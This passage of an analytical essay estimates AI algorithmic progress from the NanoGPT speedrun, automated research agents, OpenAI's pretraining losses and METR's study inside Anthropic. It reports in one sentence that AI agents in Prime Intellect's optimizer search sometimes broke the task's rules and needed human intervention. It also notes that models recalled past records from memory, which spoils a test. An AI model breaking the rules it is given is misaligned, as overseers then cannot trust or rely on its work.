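| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, mixture-of-experts, optimizers | Very large for the transformer, probably under 10-fold for everything else since 2018 |
| Longer texts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Important, but no figure |
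| Optimization for particular hardware | Faster attention code, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Filtering, expert examples, distillation | Important, but no figure for training |
| Changes that are hard to express as efficiency | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, tools | No figure |

The last category is open to dispute. A commenter argued that reasoning training can be measured as efficiency, since a small model with it can match a larger one without it. Davidson and colleagues measure post-training this way.

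To check his account, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small public training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy calculates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, based on 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, a model trained with nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after about three hours of training on eight newer chips. The training cost $73, roughly 600 times less than GPT-2's had seven years earlier.

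Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't say how much each contributed. Byrnes suggests 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimization and 8-fold from data, which multiply to a 600-fold gain. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for 45% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Only the 600-fold total is a measurement. The hardware figure is based on an assumed 30% annual growth in computing power per dollar, and Byrnes guessed the other three figures so that the product would match the total. The check shows that his account is possible, but other splits would fit equally well. Later changes to nanochat support a large role for data. In March 2026, a switch to a different data set cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, while the two previous improvements together had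 saved about a quarter of an hour.

### Is better data a better algorithm?

In the online discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one reader replied to Millidge's thesis, "Still counts though." Researchers have to discover good ways to choose data, much as they have to discover better optimizers. They try a filter, train small models on the data it keeps and check whether the models improve. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could run many such tests. Progress in data might then speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

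Reinforcement learning makes the boundary even less clear. A model attempts a problem many times, a checker identifies the correct attempts, and the model learns from them. Patel calls this a kind of synthetic data generation, but the data wouldn't exist without the algorithm, and much of it would be useless without a way to learn from it.

The search model therefore still works if data methods are among the candidates. Filtering differs, however, because it uses up a finite stock. Most of the data sets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web archive, and a selection can improve only so much.

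A stronger objection is that benchmark gains from data may not appear in loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions across more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Changing the training data substantially shifted the relationship between the two, while switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, hardly affected it. Two models with the same loss on general text can therefore perform quite differently on tests if they were trained on different data.

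This helps reconcile the competing explanations of past progress. The 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues and the component experiments by Gundlach and colleagues both use loss, so better data probably explains less of their results than scale-dependent gains do. A coauthor of the experiments also rejected the idea that data must account for whatever they left unexplained. Data better explains the faster rates that researchers find with benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which new data and post-training can explain more easily than scale-dependent gains can.

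### What to extrapolate

A forecast of loss should combine growth in compute with improvements to the recipe and add little for better data, but a forecast of benchmark scores should include data as a separate trend. At Patel and Han's rates, recipes and data together would give about a 9.5-fold gain in five years, and recipes alone about 2.9-fold. The rates for leading models are probably different, but anyone who merges recipes and data into one trend implicitly assumes that data will keep improving as fast as it has.

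Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. So far, developers have improved data mostly by finding or buying the best human-made examples. Once models surpass human experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, which should be harder. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. It also says the effect may be small, because data in many areas is already near the human level and progress may not have slowed there. A forecaster should at least assume slower progress from data in fields where nobody can easily check an answer.

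Better data should produce fewer jumps across many skills at once than a new architecture would, because companies collect much of it one skill at a time. Scores on a single benchmark can still jump when a company first targets the skill it tests. Most of the gains from data would probably carry over to a new architecture, because architecture hardly changed the link between loss and test performance in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments. A forecaster who expects another advance like the transformer should therefore add its gain to the existing data trend rather than restart that trend from zero.

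## Recorded searches: speedruns and automated discovery

Most searches for better algorithms leave no public trace except papers about the methods that worked. The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in May 2024, is an exception. Contributors train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can and publish the code for every record. The training text, the hardware and the target loss stay the same, so the gains come almost entirely from better methods.

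### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contributors train a transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a sample of web text reaches 3.28. The first version took 45 minutes. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 82 records had cut this to about 81 seconds by April 2026, a 33-fold gain. Each record reduced the time by about 4% on average, but progress differed greatly across three periods. The table combines METR's starting time with the list of later records that Brunborg (2026) published alongside his own record in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

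| Records | Training time | Total gain | Cut in time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 (before January 2025) | 45 minutes to 214 seconds | 12.6-fold | About 15% on average |
| The next 74 | 214 to 67.6 seconds | 3.2-fold | 1.6% on average |
| The latest two (by October 2026) | 67.6 to 6.7 seconds | 10-fold | 41%, then 83% |

The first period was fast mainly because contributors were catching up with published research. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing work 3-fold, and new inventions 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Some of the biggest early gains took little originality. Switching to a newly released library for computing attention, for example, made training 30% faster.

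Progress was also uneven over time. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). A forecaster in June 2025 could easily have concluded that contributors had run out of ideas.

### Which kinds of change helped most

Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments on LSTMs and transformers, asked the AI model Claude to assign each record to one category. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach reports that architecture contributed the most. This category covers changes inside the transformer, such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, so these records still fit the fixed-architecture model. METR found that early records mostly changed the architecture, while later ones more often improved the optimizer or the low-level code that runs on the chips.

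Gundlach also used AI models to estimate how many operations each record needed. Nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, while running them faster contributed only about 1.1-fold. But the starting code was already highly optimized, so that figure doesn't include earlier engineering gains.

Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale improved by about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The speedrun competition moved much faster because it applied several years of published research in a few months. His rate is very close to the one his team's experiments imply for models of this size from 2012 to 2023. But for 2019 to 2023, which both methods cover, the experiments give a gain of 2.9-fold and the speedrun rate gives 6.8-fold. He suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on small models and that his team's experiments missed some innovations.

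### Did the gains shrink?

After the first 17 records, gains per record fell to about a tenth of their earlier size because contributors had used up most of the published techniques they could borrow. The drop looks like a thin tail, but gains barely shrank within the next 74 records, averaging 1.7% in the first half and 1.5% in the second.

An exponential tail with an average time cut of 1.6% fits those 74 records well. It predicts a median cut of 1.1% and a largest cut of about 7.5%. The actual figures were about 1% and 8.1%.

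The next two records don't fit the same exponential distribution, which gives a 41% cut a chance of less than one in a trillion. Even a power-law tail with exponent 2 and the same average would produce a cut like Brunborg's 83% only about once in 50,000 records. At the pace of the previous 74 records, the progress from these two would have taken more than three years.

The 41% record combined at least six changes, including a new optimizer, fewer layers and a large table of n-grams (short sequences of tokens), so it counts as several draws. Brunborg's record is harder to explain that way. He used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table of the tokens that follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some rare passages, including one from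 *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, while the record model's loss is between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

This gain looks more like a new type of improvement than a lucky find among the old types. The table lets the model use far more text than it could train on in seven seconds, so the gain comes partly from data, even though the rules fix the data set. An earlier record used a related idea, a learned table for pairs of tokens, and its 5.3% cut was one of the largest of its period. A forecaster might have noticed that this direction was promising, but the sizes of the previous steps gave no indication of a tenfold gain.

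### What a one-percent speedup takes

METR also estimated how much work went into the search, including the ideas that failed. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent a total of about 142 hours on six records, for a 9.8% gain, or 14 hours per percentage point. An AI model that read the code changes gave lower figures, which METR scaled up to match the contributors' estimates. After scaling, each 1% speedup took about 16 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost about $2,500.

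Most of that time went into failed ideas. One contributor spent about 20 hours exploring before finding the idea behind a 0.7% gain. Another record came from trying about 30 ideas over three days. Most of them failed, but a new form of attention cut the record time by 3.1%. Computing power was a minor constraint. One of the two contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each used only $3,000 to $4,000 worth of computing power across all their records.

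Each percentage point of improvement took about the same effort as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. One likely reason is that contributors can add each improvement to the previous ones, instead of keeping only the best of many separate attempts.

Steady returns per hour can still be too low for runaway growth. METR estimates that cumulative human work was worth about $50,000 by record 19 and $250,000 by record 82. Effort therefore doubled 2.3 times while speed doubled 1.2 times, which gives returns to research, r, of about 0.5, below the threshold of 1. Counting the outside research that contributors relied on would probably raise r, as would including the two large records. METR considers its effort estimates highly uncertain.

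### AI agents in the same search

METR used the $2,500 figure to define an AI agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. An agent that quickly finds a few easy improvements and then stalls has a low horizon, even if those improvements cost very little.

METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each, including experiments, and started them from record 78, a time of 85.6 seconds. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, mostly by varying a few settings. The competition's maintainer judged that 50% to 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5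 was good enough to keep, and rejected changes that worked only for this exact target.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% speedup cost $1,000 of labour instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The measured speedups, which were small, don't depend on this assumption.

Agents had also contributed to four official records by April 2026, each with a human partner. Each record cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%, which was fairly typical for the period. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

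METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The AI company Prime Intellect has since tested all three. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 attempts by 18 models at another version of the speedrun, in which only the optimizer and related settings can change. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target.

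In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39% and GPT-5.5 8%. Fable 5 made about half of its progress in the first day and took more than seven additional days to make the rest. These results can't be converted into expenditure horizons, because the score is in steps and the agents started well behind the human record. But they do show that METR's figures are out of date as a guide to what the best agents can do.

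Catching up to an existing record is also easier than beating it. METR discarded an earlier set of runs because it found that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name past speedrun records from memory. None of the models in Prime Intellect's comparison beat the human record.

### Automated search before language models

Researchers were automating the search for better designs long before AI agents could write code. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google introduced neural architecture search, in which one network proposes designs for another and learns from their test results. They used it to design the layers and connections of image-recognition networks. After testing 12,800 candidates, they found a design with an error rate of 3.65% on a standard set of small images, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a similar human design. In follow-up work at Google, a design found on small images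 also did well on much larger ones.

The search method mattered less than people had assumed. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared ENAS, a leading method at the time, with random search, which samples designs from the same set of options. Random search did at least as well on both an image task and a language task. Much of the success of these systems therefore came from the people who had chosen a set of options in which most designs were already good.

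Google's AutoML-Zero (2020) removed most of that human guidance. It started from empty programs and built learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. Good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion, so the system had to test huge numbers of them on very small image tasks. It rediscovered simple neural networks, the standard way of training them, and several known refinements, but it produced nothing that replaced the methods used in large models.

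Primer, which Google researchers published in 2021, started from the transformer instead. An evolutionary search changed the transformer's code and tested thousands of variants in small language models. Most of the gain came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the activation function and adding to attention a small convolution that mixes neighbouring positions. Primer matched an older transformer design with about a quarter of the compute at 500 million parameters, and a comparable transformer with about a third of the compute at 1.9 billion. Speedrun contributors later borrowed the squared activation function.

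### Search with language models

Language models have made automated search waste far fewer tries, because they can propose sensible edits to existing code instead of random changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has models rewrite a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It can work on any program that a computer can score, and typically needs thousands of candidates. It made a key piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google used this change in training a leading model, which shows that the gain held at full scale, but it came from better engineering rather than a new learning algorithm.

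In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran one of the largest documented searches for better optimizers. Over two weeks, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 training runs. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports a best result of 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990 at the time. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, including ones that people had published days earlier. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, sometimes because an agent had stopped working or broken the rules.

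The AI company Recursive reported larger gains on a different problem, training a small language model as well as possible with little compute. Its system found a way to match the previous best loss 1.3 times faster, according to *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, about 3%, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. That is twice the average improvement in this period, but far smaller than the improvements in the two records that followed within months.

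So far, automated searches have mostly produced small improvements of the kind the speedrun already had in abundance. They could still speed up progress a great deal by finding many of these at once. But Prime Intellect's search for new ideas failed, which is a reason to doubt that the 2026 agents it tested would have found an advance as important as the transformer. Fable 5's much stronger results don't settle the question, because that test did not require originality.

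### What small searches can miss

Failed attempts are still the biggest gap in the evidence. The speedrun's public history contains only the ideas that worked, and contributors' memories are a poor substitute for a log. Prime Intellect published the logs of all its roughly 10,000 runs, including failures. But the runs aren't independent, because many tested small variations on the same method. The agents also sometimes abandoned a promising optimizer before tuning its learning rate, so a failed run may reflect a bad test of a good idea.

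A gain in a small model also does not always carry over to a large one. Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the third speedrun record, is the best evidence that it can. Developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach also found that the speedrun's improvements helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost as much as one with 124 million. But even the 1.5-billion-parameter model is far smaller than leading models, and Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that speedrun methods scale.

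The speedrun's rules also exclude some of the most important kinds of progress. Contributors can't make the model much larger, so they couldn't have discovered the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. A design that is slightly worse at this scale but improves faster with compute wouldn't set a record. The target is a fixed loss, so techniques that don't lower loss, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, wouldn't count as progress.

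## What developers' own records show

Developers keep most of the data on their largest models private, so competitions like the NanoGPT speedrun can't show how those models improve. Some of the data became public in autumn 2026, when OpenAI released the losses of its models back to 2022, Anthropic let outside researchers examine its internal data, and Google DeepMind reported its own rate of progress. The companies' records support different conclusions about whether progress has sped up, partly because they measure different things.

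### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. It measured the losses on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. Code is much more predictable than prose. If the losses are in natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 is equivalent to choosing, on average, among about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

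| Model | Year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | About 0.82 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2026 | 0.76 |

OpenAI's post gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the mathematics model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, which come from Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling rule and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft described this as close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He also points out that OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

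Researchers at METR fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speedup at between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

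At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it would have in about five years at the old rate. By the usual measure, that is a jump of more than four years. But that measure depends on the old rate being a sensible trend to extend, and there are good reasons to doubt that it was.

### A slowdown was the normal expectation

Under a standard scaling law, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss (the part above a fixed floor) shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. Suppose the floor is 0.5, the exponent is 0.1 and effective compute grows twelvefold a year, with training compute growing fourfold and better methods adding a threefold gain. Starting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91, loss would fall by about 0.09 in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.055 in the third.

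By contrast, OpenAI's losses fell by 0.022 a year around GPT-4's level, which on the same assumptions corresponds to effective compute growing only about 1.7-fold a year. That is less than half the usual growth in training compute alone at leading companies, without counting any better methods, so the years before 2026 look more like a stall in progress than a trend.

If effective compute had grown twelvefold every year after GPT-4, loss would have reached about 0.67 by autumn 2026. The model that began solving open mathematics problems still had a loss of 0.76. So the acceleration may have been a partial return to the earlier trend, and AI Impacts does not count catching up after a long standstill as a jump.

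How far this holds depends on the floor, which OpenAI doesn't know. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to produce two drops in loss if the exponent is 0.1. The second drop ends in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects the next set of new capabilities.

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 95 times | 23 times |
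| 0.6 | 745 times | 315 times |
| 0.65 | 5,400 times | 25,000 times |

With a floor of 0.5, the reducible loss fell from 0.41 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.58, and 1.58 to the tenth power is about 95. With a floor of 0.6, it fell from 0.31 to 0.16, a ratio of 1.94, which gives about 745. An outsider can't tell from the losses alone which floor is closer to the truth.

The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 took about three and a half years, so a 95-fold gain averages about 3.7-fold a year and a 745-fold gain about 6.6-fold. The average would exceed twelvefold a year only if the floor were above roughly 0.65. But the exponent is as uncertain as the floor, and a lower exponent would raise all of these figures. The series is fairly good evidence that progress in OpenAI's pretraining was uneven, but it is much harder to tell whether the average since 2023 was unusually fast.

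The floor matters even more for the next step, from 0.76 to 0.69, which would take a little over five months at the rate METR measured for 2026. If the floor is 0.5, that step would require a 23-fold increase in effective compute, which is ambitious but imaginable for a company with a new data centre and several good ideas. A higher floor could require a 315-fold increase, which would take something extraordinary to achieve in the same time.

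### What happened in 2026

One explanation is that OpenAI built larger models after a long delay. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, by late 2024 companies were reportedly getting too little from ever larger pretraining runs, and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 reinforced doubts about scaling them further. A company that keeps buying chips through such a period can later increase pretraining compute very quickly.

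Research may also have been held up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the accumulated research and then scaled up rapidly several times. The five or six months between the March model and the later ones would be long enough for even the largest training runs, which outsiders usually estimate take three or four months. Gw isn't certain of this explanation, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

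A third possibility is that AI systems helped to find the improvements. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation". It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Its modest claim about automation is fairly credible, since OpenAI has elsewhere been keen to publicize AI's growing role in research.

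The acceleration could also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new tokenizer tends to produce longer tokens, so an uncorrected switch would have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4 and made the old trend look too flat. The switch can't explain a fall in loss among models that share the new tokenizer. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small, though every model was tested on the same text, so an unusual sample would affect them all.

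The philosopher Toby Ord has a different worry, that newer models are better at code because developers train them on more of it. If so, their losses on OpenAI's code would exaggerate their general improvement. Vladimir Ivanov tested a similar concern on 19 downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all published after the models' training data ended. Loss predicted a model's general capability about equally well whichever text he used. That weakens Ord's objection, but Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models, so he could not check whether their 2026 acceleration also appears on ordinary prose.

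A delayed increase in compute, combined with delayed research, seems to be the best explanation. It accounts for both the flat years and the steep one, and it matches OpenAI's own explanation. Anthropic's record also gives it some support. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

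For a forecaster, the explanations differ mainly in what should happen next. If the cause was a backlog of chips and ideas, loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog runs out. If AI help was the main cause, the fast rate should last or increase. Correcting for the tokenizer would make the decline in earlier years steeper but barely change the 2027 forecast.

### Loss and capability moved at different times

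General measures of capability show no break in early 2026 like the one in loss. METR compared OpenAI's series with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and with a similar index of its own. In a December research note reported by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays about the same. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

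Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models fit the idea. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have nearly the same loss, while their scores rise from 130 to 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.

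Ivanov estimated the size of this hidden part of progress among downloadable models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, and by 13.3 points a year among the best downloadable models. About half of the improvement (interval 35% to 75%) therefore didn't depend on lower loss. Ivanov notes that this may not hold for the leading closed models.

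Capability can improve steadily even when the sources of progress change a lot. At OpenAI, post-training seems to have sustained the trend through 2024 and 2025, and pretraining accounted for part of the progress in 2026. A forecaster would have missed the stall in pretraining by tracking only the capability index, and most of the progress during the stall by tracking only loss.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

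From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes the main results at length.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering other evidence as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

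METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this figure is very uncertain. If the effects of the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, and all other causes together would have raised it to about 1.2 times. METR thinks these other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

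Staff told METR that AI mostly works as an assistant and seldom makes important contributions by itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

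Code output gives a more cautious estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than a doubling of the average researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, doubling research output may not double progress, which also depends on compute for experiments and the returns to research.

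Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not public, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. The 1.9 figure is public and has a stated interval, but the 80% share depends largely on METR's judgement of data that outsiders cannot see.

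Anthropic's acceleration may instead be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's slope doubled in late 2025, so each company had one acceleration of about the same size. This explanation is compatible with METR's statement that other causes mattered in late 2025. But it would also have to explain the high scores of the models Anthropic trained in the summer and autumn of 2026, about a year after the break.

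One of Anthropic's own model reports estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the same scores and found that they also fit a single jump with the arrival of the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. There are too few models to tell this pattern from a smooth doubling. The difference matters a good deal for a five-year forecast, because a jump caused by one larger model happens once, while a steeper slope adds to every later year.

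METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that assessment, which changed several times during the study as new information came in. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that baseline was too low, part of the doubling is again a return to a normal rate.

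### Google DeepMind's different account

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

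In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both accounts could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly during the autumn, or if AI replaced human work without raising the overall pace. Google's October account deserves more weight for the period it covers because it included measurements and the interview did not.

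The difference between Google and Anthropic may also be real. Companies adopt AI tools at different speeds, and a steady index at Google is compatible with a faster one at Anthropic, particularly if Anthropic was catching up in reasoning training. But Google's steady index is evidence against the idea that AI help had doubled the pace of progress across the whole industry by October.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. He looks at the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Inside OpenAI, this length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than prominent forecasts had implied. He compares this growth with forecasts, not with OpenAI's earlier pace, so the comparison can't rule out an acceleration.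 It does suggest that a doubling of task length on well-specified tasks would mean a smaller gain on messy ones, which are common in research.

### Compute multipliers and double counting

Leading companies also track individual improvements, which Amodei calls compute multipliers. In 2025 he guessed that they combined to give about 4-fold progress a year. Eight 1.2-fold improvements in a year would be enough, as would two 2-fold improvements. A rare 10-fold improvement would bring more than a year and a half of progress at once, so on Amodei's account the trend should look mostly smooth, with occasional small jumps.

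Byrnes says this figure double-counts better use of chips. That can happen if a company counts chips or dollars, but not if it counts the operations in a training run, because idle chips perform no operations.

A company could also overestimate its total gain by multiplying the gains it recorded for each new method instead of measuring the methods together. This would happen if the gains overlap, as they did for the transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

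Comparing whole models avoids this. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match their newest model. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model, so the gain is about 3-fold. Part of this gain may come from methods that work better at larger scale. To remove that part, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

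The correction is small because the reference algorithm is only a year old and compute has grown only threefold. It would be enormous if the reference were an LSTM and compute had grown by many orders of magnitude. Davidson therefore thinks that scale-dependent gains hardly distort the companies' internal figures. He may well be right, but he is guessing at their method and all his numbers are made up. He asks companies to publish both calculations, which would show whether he is right.

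OpenAI's losses allow a rough check on Amodei's figure. Progress of 4-fold a year would have multiplied effective compute by about 128 in the three and a half years after GPT-4, before any growth in training compute. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1, the whole drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 required 95 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5 and 745 times if it is 0.6. Larger training runs would then have contributed between nothing and a sixfold increase. Either OpenAI's pretraining methods improved more slowly than Amodei's guess, or OpenAI did hold back on larger training runs for most of the period, or the exponent is lower than 0.1. A rate of 4-fold a year looks closer to the top of the plausible range for OpenAI's pretraining than to the middle, though this check doesn't prove Byrnes right.

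### Overlooked ideas

Pachocki thinks pretraining research could soon speed up far more abruptly than any of these records suggest. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and important results then began to arrive one after another. Pachocki expects that something similar could happen in deep learning, where researchers have often missed simple insights for years. If many such insights remain undiscovered, a model good enough to notice them could find a large number at once, which he says could conceivably happen as early as 2027.

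It would be enough for the argument if AI became very good at proposing changes to pretraining. People could still choose the goals, run the clusters and make the final decisions.

Developers have overlooked large improvements that were already available to them. They followed Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data for two years before anyone corrected it, and the correction needed no new technology. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun left their computers' ordinary processors mostly idle through more than 90 records, until one of them used those processors for a tenfold gain. It is much less clear how many insights of this size remain, because nobody can count overlooked ideas.

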